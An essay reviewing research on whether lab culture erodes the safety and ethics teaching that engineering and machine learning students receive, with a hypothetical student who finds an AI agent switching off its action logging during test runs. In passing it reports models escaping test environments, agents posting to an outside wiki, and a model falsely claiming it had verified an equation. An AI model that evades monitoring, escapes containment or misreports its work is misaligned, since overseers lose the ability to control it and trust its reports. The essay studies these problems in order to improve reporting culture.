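Engineering students seem to lose interest in the public good during their degrees. Cech (2014), in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, repeatedly asked the same students at four American colleges how much they valued social consciousness, their ethical duties as professionals, and knowing how people use machines and what effects technology has. Their concern for public welfare declined significantly during their studies, and it did not return among those who took engineering jobs.

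Students' own commitments were related to what they thought their programmes emphasised. They saw ethical and social issues as less central than basic mathematics and science. The four colleges had very different histories and missions, and two had adopted innovative teaching, yet their students' beliefs about public welfare differed little. So it may be hard for a college to resist the habits of the wider profession, even when it sets out to teach differently.

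Cech followed the same people over time, so differences between one year's intake and the next can't explain her results, as they could in most of the surveys of medical students. But engineering education may not have caused the change. Students in other subjects might also lose some of their idealism between 18 and 22, and we can't tell whether they do from a decline among engineers. Her study also covered engineers in general and took place well before the recent growth of AI, so it provides little direct evidence about machine learning students now.

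A newer study should show whether the decline also occurs among less privileged students. *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern in a University System* (Wilson and Bowen, 2025) describes a plan to survey engineering students every year from autumn 2025 at five California State University campuses. The students in Cech's study were mostly white and relatively wealthy, whereas half of the undergraduates in the California State system receive Pell grants, which are federal aid for students from poorer families. Earlier research suggests that science and engineering students of colour put more value on working for social change, so their concern might decline less.

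Wilson and Bowen planned to repeat Cech's questions exactly, which will make the two sets of results easier to compare. They also planned to give students a short summary of their college's links with military contractors and ask what they thought of it. Reading the summary might make some students more concerned about public welfare, which would hide part of any decline in that concern. Their paper describes the plan and reports no results.

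### Choosing a first job

Abdalla and colleagues studied how students make decisions when looking for work. They surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, nearly all from universities that required some ethics teaching. The questions covered military work, exploitative working conditions, the environment, privacy and mental health, but not the safety of AI systems.

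The students ranked six considerations in choosing a job. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.3, and ethical concerns came last, with an average of 5.0. Many students were anxious about finding any job. Others openly said they wanted the money or a famous name on their CV, and one said that a company's benefits outweighed "my personal contribution" to its unethical actions.

Some students had applied to companies whose activities conflicted with their stated concerns. When the researchers gave them examples of this and asked whether it changed their minds, 55% said they were now less likely to apply. Abdalla and her colleagues present this figure as low, but it is higher than the ranking might lead us to expect. Students can easily say this in a survey, though, and nobody checked whether they turned down a job.

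This survey can't show that ethics teaching failed, because it had no comparison group of students who hadn't been taught ethics. Those students might have cared even less. The teaching may also have neglected students' future responsibilities at work. The researchers looked at syllabuses from the six institutions with the most respondents, and only one explicitly treated students as future workers with moral responsibilities. A student could do well in the other courses without ever considering what to do if an employer asked them to do something wrong.

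Students also tended to think that their field cared less than they did. For example, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1% thought that strong concern was the field's view. This comparison may exaggerate the misunderstanding, because if only 22% of people are strongly concerned, it is correct to say that the typical person isn't. But students also overestimated indifference. While 26% had no concern about companies that harm people's mental health, 43% thought that the field had none.

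Abdalla and her colleagues suggest that students may not realise others share their concerns because they rarely see anyone act on them. A student might therefore keep quiet in a lab meeting and help convince others that nobody is concerned. One student who worked on the study asked not to be named in its acknowledgements for fear of harming their career.

### What junior researchers keep to themselves at companies

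Company researchers face some of the same pressures as students in university labs, but their work can reach the public much sooner. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2025), Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan interviewed 25 people from 12 technology companies, two of whom had since moved to universities, about the harm their research might do to society. The interviews took place in the summer of 2023. Few of the interviewees' examples concerned AI safety in particular.

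The junior researchers were especially reluctant to discuss possible harms. One was working on an algorithm that swaps people's faces in images, and had thought about how people, especially those under 18, might misuse it. This researcher never mentioned it to anyone in charge, saying "I don't want to be a buzz killer" when a manager is excited about something. Another, the newest member of a team, preferred to talk about how the research could help colleagues rather than about the harm it could do.

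Neither described a threat. The first wanted to show the research was valuable to the company, and the second was still working out how to fit in. Both had already recognised that their work could do harm, so another lecture on recognising harm would probably not have helped.

Some researchers did fear retribution. One said that they and their colleagues were reluctant to tell managers about possible harms because the company had earlier laid off people who worked on AI ethics. The company may have had purely financial reasons for the layoffs, but the remaining employees could still conclude that ethics was a risky subject. This is one person's account, and the interviews don't show how many people in these companies felt the same.

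Those who did raise concerns were often ignored. At one company, a team disregarded the research group's guidelines when it built facial recognition into tools for the company's own workers. At another, a researcher wrote a paper on the limitations of some AI models, but by the time it was published, the product team had already used the models in new features to meet a quarterly goal. A junior researcher who sees this happen might reasonably decide that raising concerns isn't worth the effort.

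Company researchers also passed responsibility to others, as those in the universities did. Many thought that product teams should deal with harm, because those teams decide how to use the research. Confidentiality agreements kept some researchers from finding out whether a product team would use their work. Others relied on people outside the company. One computational biologist, asked about harm, could think only of people making biological weapons, and saw little need to worry because "the government will definitely notice".

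All but two of the 25, including some who specialised in responsible AI, also confused preventing harm to society with other parts of research ethics, such as protecting the privacy of study participants. The university researchers who relied on their IRBs had made the same mistake. A good course could correct it fairly easily, which suggests that the problem is partly a lack of teaching and not only a discouraging workplace.

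Working at a company could also make researchers more careful. Several thought harder about what might go wrong once they knew their research would go into a product. One team was uncomfortable releasing a computer vision algorithm that treated gender as strictly binary until they could address this, even though a product manager was pressing them to finish. A new researcher on that team would have seen colleagues push back somewhat against a deadline.

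Deng and colleagues found many of their participants through personal contacts and company mailing lists, and these participants may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten of the 12 companies had at least 25,000 employees and the other two had at least 5,000. The interviews probably did not cover OpenAI or Anthropic, two leading AI developers, because both had far fewer employees at the time.

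### Two resignations in the autumn of 2026

Some of what the public knows about the culture of those two companies comes from people who have left. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, and that they were "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. A few months earlier, both companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Unlike most of the research on students, Coxon's criticism was about AI safety in the strict sense.

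Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. This is alarming about the company's readiness, but it also means that a senior employee could say such a thing openly, and junior researchers at Anthropic will have seen him do it.

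David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years there, during which he led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in the *Atlantic*, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moved too quickly from one launch to the next to take enough care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

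Robinson objected mainly to OpenAI's trial-and-error approach of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He argued in the essay that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). If he is right, researchers who join the company learn to treat public failures as a normal way to discover problems. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

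Two people's accounts don't show how most employees saw the same companies. People who resign in protest are probably among the most worried, and those who were content had no reason to write an essay. Neither man described how students or new researchers learn. But both had worked at these companies for years, and independently made much the same complaint, that competition and speed were crowding out caution. The university researchers had said something similar about the race to publish.

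OpenAI had also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that there was no reported connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure. The company may have had good reasons, but colleagues who knew only the news reports could take the dismissals as a warning, as some researchers had taken the earlier layoffs of ethics staff elsewhere.

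There is also some evidence of more careful behaviour. After their models broke out, both companies said they were pausing some tests while they added monitoring and safeguards. OpenAI also delayed a model's release over safety concerns, according to KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). New researchers might learn more from a delay like this than from a policy document, because everyone working towards the launch would notice it. They would probably learn most if they knew who had raised the concern and what happened to that person afterwards.

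## Could lab norms cancel out safety teaching in machine learning courses?

No study seems to have followed machine learning students from a safety course into a lab to see whether they kept to what they had learned. One likely reason is that AI safety researchers mostly study models. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 by type of evidence and found that 93.8% relied on automated measurements and about 1% studied people.

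The closest evidence comes from other sciences, where surveys have linked researchers' habits to their supervisors and to the pressure to publish. Most of these surveys cover questionable research practices, such as leaving out an inconvenient result or claiming to have predicted a surprising one. These practices seldom put anyone in immediate danger, but they resemble concealing a safety problem because the researcher leaves out something that would make the work look worse.

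The table lists the main ways wards seem to change trainees' behaviour, each with a lab counterpart and a finding that would count against that counterpart.

| On the ward | In the lab | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a senior doctor | Copying an advisor or older student who investigates or ignores odd results | Students of careful and careless advisors document problems equally often |
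| Needing a senior doctor's good assessment | Needing an advisor's funding, references and approval | Students with their own funding and a second advisor stay silent as often as the rest |
| Having no time for the taught procedure | Racing to a conference deadline | Labs document as many problems in the week before a deadline as in other weeks |
| Getting no answer to an incident report | Getting no answer after pointing out a model's behaviour | Students who got no answer report the next problem as readily as those who did |
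| Wanting to belong to the team | Not wanting to spoil a project that excites everyone | Students who feel closest to their group raise the most concerns |

### Learning from an advisor

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) suggested that new AI researchers might naturally copy the experienced people in their labs, and asked senior researchers to guide them. The suggestion was a reasonable guess based on staff analysis and two workshops. In a focus group for *Stakeholders' perspectives on research integrity training practices*, someone who studies research integrity imagined a junior researcher thinking, "my supervisor does this, why I should not do this also". Participants wanted institutions to train supervisors as well as students.

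For *Questionable research practices in student final theses*, Krishna and Peter (2018) surveyed 207 psychology students and recent graduates in Germany. Those who thought their supervisor was more tolerant of questionable practices reported using more of them. But the students' own attitudes predicted their behaviour better, and most said they had used none of the practices. Krishna and Peter concluded that lecturers in research methods need not assume that thesis work will undo their teaching.

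The students described their supervisors' attitudes and their own behaviour in the same questionnaire, so some may have assumed that their supervisors agreed with them. Their field had also spent years arguing about unreliable results, whereas a machine learning student may have had one lecture on dangerous model behaviour.

An advisor's power over a student probably lasts longer than a senior doctor's. Medical students move between departments every few weeks or months, but a doctoral student may need the same person's approval for five years. Where the rules are unclear, the advisor's opinion can also serve as the rule. One commenter in the online discussions collected for *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills* (2026) advised students who use AI in their research to check their university's policies and how "your advisors, committees and collaborators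 feel".

The evidence that better supervision improves research habits is mixed. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 6,813 researchers in the Netherlands and found that those who had received more mentoring in responsible research were no less likely to frequently use at least one questionable practice.

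### Deadlines, unanswered warnings and loyalty

In the Dutch survey, pressure to publish had a clearer link with questionable practices. For each standard deviation of extra pressure, researchers had 22% higher odds of frequently using at least one. General work pressure made no significant difference to those odds, and stress had no effect in the German survey. So a lab may influence students more through pressure to publish than by keeping them busy. Both surveys questioned people only once, and the Dutch one had a response rate of about 21% at the institutions where researchers could calculate it.

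Machine learning labs have to meet fixed conference deadlines. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) notes that nearly seven months pass between submitting a paper to a conference and presenting it, by which time the research may be out of date. A lab that misses a deadline because it is investigating a strange result could easily lose its lead to a competitor.

Students who find a flaw in somebody else's published work may get no answer either. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) proposes that conferences set aside space for papers that challenge earlier ones, because unpaid reviewers can't catch every mistake. Without such a space, a student who discovers that a published safety test doesn't work may struggle to get anyone's attention. This would discourage the student from looking for the next flaw, though that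 is a guess.

The evidence is mixed on whether loyalty and concern for reputation keep AI workers quiet about safety. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on a study in which AI workers kept their safety concerns to themselves because they feared damaging their reputations. But *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), published the same autumn, described leading researchers openly challenging their own companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast.

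These reports don't necessarily conflict. An employee can talk to a journalist and still say nothing in a meeting, and a famous researcher risks less by objecting than someone who joined last month. If a team admires people who object, wanting to belong might even make a newcomer speak up.

### A dangerous result nine days before a deadline

Suppose a student called Ana has taken an AI safety course that taught her what to do when a model does something dangerous: save the record of what it did, repeat the test and tell whoever is responsible. She joins a lab nine days before a conference deadline. The group is finishing a paper about an AI agent that repairs faulty software, and asks her to check the results. She finds that in 3 of 400 test runs, the agent switched off the program recording its actions and then completed the repair. The lab's scoring system counts all three runs as successes.

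Her course may already have helped, because a student who hadn't taken it might have checked only the scores. This is conjecture, since nobody has compared what students notice in a lab with and without such a course.

Ana then has to decide whether the three runs matter. An older student tells her that agents do odd things all the time. He has watched thousands of runs to her few hundred, so she has some reason to believe him. Residents deferred to a supervisor's experience in much the same way, but this example only assumes that machine learning students would too.

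She asks her advisor whether it is normal for the agent to switch off the recording. The advisor says it is probably a fault in the set-up and that they can look at it after the deadline. The trial with the scripted surgeon suggests that an answer like this could be enough to silence her. But the advisor's answer is hypothetical, and another advisor might have stopped the work.

The group could still mention the runs in the paper. A sentence would take a minute to write, but a reviewer might criticize the paper for it, and repeating the tests properly could take most of the remaining time. In the Dutch survey, which was not specific to machine learning, 17.0% of researchers said they frequently wrote too little about the flaws and limitations of their studies. The figure was 21.2% among doctoral candidates and other junior researchers, and 13.7% among associate and full professors.

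After the deadline, the group starts another paper and nobody mentions the three runs. If Ana reminds her advisor and they investigate, the lab has only delayed what her course taught her to do. If she decides such things don't matter and stops reading the records, the lab has undone the lesson. Which of these would happen is again conjecture, and whether lab norms cancel out teaching depends mostly on it.

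### A lab without a patient or a reporting duty

Ana's three runs hurt nobody. A doctor who gives the wrong drug can see the patient who might suffer, but Ana would have to imagine someone using a future system. This probably makes it easier for her to let the matter go. It should also make the problem easier to admit, because she has no frightened family to face and probably no lawsuit to fear.

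Hospitals also have a form for reporting errors and an agreed duty to use it, even if many trainees never learn how. Many labs have no rule about which model behaviour a researcher should report, or to whom. In September 2026, even OpenAI had not yet settled its rules for telling the public about such behaviour. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its AI agents wrote to outside websites. Outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers.

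Less than two weeks later, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, voluntary rules for disclosing when its models behave in unintended ways, along with six reports. The company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). A student who had taken a safety course that spring could not have learned either procedure.

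The law may not supply the missing rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) pointed out that a clearly risky act, such as releasing a model without following the company's own safety protocol, might not break any existing law.

A lab's habits can contradict a rule only if the lab has agreed on one. Ana's course may have taught her one lecturer's idea of good practice, which her advisor has never heard of. The problem would then resemble that of the British courses that hardly mentioned incident reporting, and the first remedy would be to agree on a rule. Until then, no one could find out whether labs were teaching students to ignore it.

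### When AI agents do the work

AI agents now do much of the work in many labs while people supervise them, which changes what a newcomer sees. One contributor to the discussions about graduate students described physically connecting hardware and then telling Claude Code, an AI agent, what was attached. A student who would once have watched an older colleague look for a fault may now mostly read an agent's summary of how it found one.

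If an agent had checked the 400 runs for Ana, she might never have learned about the three unless somebody had told the agent to look for such behaviour. Agents can also set a bad example. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, when it had not. What students learn from such an incident will depend on whether they see their supervisor catch it and stop the work or dismiss it as unimportant.

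Agents could also weaken the effect of a deadline, because they can repeat a test overnight and draft a report in minutes. People have to tell an agent what to do, often in writing, so researchers could read those instructions to see whether a lab asks its agents to record dangerous behaviour or only to improve the score. A ward's unwritten rules leave no such record. All of this is speculation for now.

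### Asking students and testing advisors

Joshua Liao, the medical student in the delivery room, also led the development of a questionnaire that labs could adapt. Liao, Etchegaray and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing Medical Students' Perceptions of Patient Safety*, tested it on final-year students at three American medical schools, and 228 of 367 (62%) replied. The questionnaire covers five aspects of the places where students trained: safety culture, teamwork, openness about errors, professional behaviour, and how comfortable students felt raising concerns. Depending on the school, 47% to 74% of answers about teamwork were positive, but only 10% to 27% of answers about openness about errors were. Students who rated any of the five aspects more highly also tended to think patients were safer.

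Some of the statements would need little rewriting for a lab. In one, the student knew where to direct questions about patient safety. In another, a superior behaved inappropriately but the student did not report it for fear of a worse evaluation. A lab version could cover whether students know whom to tell when a model does something dangerous, and whether they have ever kept quiet for fear of losing their place on a paper.

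Rewording the questionnaire for machine learning labs would not be enough. Larramendy-Magnin, Anthoine and colleagues (2019), in *Refining the medical student safety attitudes and professionalism survey (MSSAPS)*, translated it for French trainees in general practice and got 213 replies. The answers did not fit the original five groups of statements, and the researchers kept 15 of the 28 statements, in three groups. The section on raising concerns, which a lab would need most, disappeared. If the questionnaire changed this much between two groups of young doctors, a version for computer scientists would need thorough testing of its own.

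Other medical researchers have used the questionnaire in ways that labs could copy. For *Undergraduate medical students' perceptions and intentions regarding patient safety during clinical clerkship*, Korean researchers interviewed students face to face and got answers from 194 of 211, though students may be franker on an anonymous form. *Assessment of safety attitudes, professionalism and exploration of medical students' experiences* describes a survey of medical interns followed by interviews with 16 of the highest and lowest scorers. Similar interviews might show what the highest-scoring labs do differently. A lab of five students can't offer much anonymity, so researchers would have to combine results from many labs. They should also question the same students before joining a lab and again a year later.

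A trial would give better evidence about advisors. Researchers could randomly choose half of a group of labs and have the advisor open each weekly meeting by asking whether a model had done anything worrying. The other labs would carry on as usual, providing the comparison that the surgeon trial lacked. After a few months, each student would check a set of results with one planted example of dangerous behaviour, and the researchers would count how many students reported it. The researchers would need ethics committee approval and would have to explain the deception afterwards.

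Such a trial would need to be fairly large. If 40% of students would report the planted example in ordinary labs and 60% would in labs where the advisor asks, the researchers would need about 95 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That figure assumes every student acts independently. Students in the same lab influence one another, so 135 students in each group, or 27 labs of five, might be more realistic.

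The researchers could also give a short safety course to a randomly chosen half of the students and test whether it helped less in ordinary labs. This would address the main question about lab norms, but it would require several times as many labs.

### Writing the rules down

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a written code of eight principles for alignment research. For example, researchers would report failures as well as successes and arrange for at least one independent team to try to break any major safety claim. They could withhold dangerous details if they said what they were withholding and why. A reader would score a paper from 0 to 2 on each principle.

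Under this code, the three runs would belong in the results. Navaie argues that in safety research a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. But the code applies only to research that claims to advance alignment, and Ana's group is writing about software repair. To cover cases like hers, a lab would need a broader rule, perhaps a single page listing what to save, whom to tell and how soon that person must reply.

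Navaie also checked ten alignment papers against part of the proposal. Nine discussed their limitations in some detail, which is better than the Dutch survey might suggest. None cited an independent check of its main claim. Only four reported how the system behaved in the worst case or under attack, and all four came from areas where such testing is the subject of the research. One person judged all ten papers, so these figures are only a rough guide. They also cover only what researchers published, not what was discussed in the lab.

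A written rule has little effect if nobody reads it. Across surveys of doctoral candidates in Norway from 2010 to 2020, an average of 28.8% knew about their department's written research integrity policies, according to *Research Integrity Attitudes and Behaviors are Difficult to alter*. AI companies' safety documents often contain little about culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety plans of 12 AI companies, and eight scored 10% or lower on risk culture. However, a careful company with a short document would also score badly.

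*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on disasters such as the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, and warns that organisations can turn safety procedures into rituals. It recommends that organisations accept and reward "curmudgeons", people who are relentlessly critical. A lab could follow this advice by assigning one member of each project to look for problems with it, and making that person an author of the paper. Raising questions like Ana's about the recording would then be part of that person's job.

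### What a course can do on its own

A course can help even in a lab that discourages what the course taught. Suppose, using invented figures, that a course raises the chance that a student recognises a dangerous result from 40% to 80%. In a lab where half of the students who recognise one document it, the course raises the share who document it from 20% to 40%. In a discouraging lab where only one in ten does so, the share rises from 4% to 8%. The discouraging lab reduces the benefit from 20 percentage points to 4. It would remove the benefit entirely only if nobody there documented dangerous results, or if working there taught students to stop recognising them.

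The surveys give some support to this view. In Germany, students' own attitudes were the best predictor of their behaviour. In the Netherlands, researchers had 12% lower odds of frequently using a questionable practice for each standard deviation increase in their belief in the norms of good science, and 9% lower odds for each standard deviation increase in their belief that colleagues followed those norms. Martinez's survey of training and role models among residents and medical students is consistent with these findings.

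The researchers' beliefs may not have come from courses, which weakens this argument. In Norway, attitudes changed little over the decade even though candidates rated their teaching in research integrity fairly highly. People who believe in good science may also be more reluctant to admit bad habits in a survey.

A course would probably help more if students practised awkward conversations as well as learning what to document. Ana knew how to save a record and repeat a test, but she might have got further if she had also practised replying to an advisor who wants to wait, by asking for a date when the group would look at the three runs.
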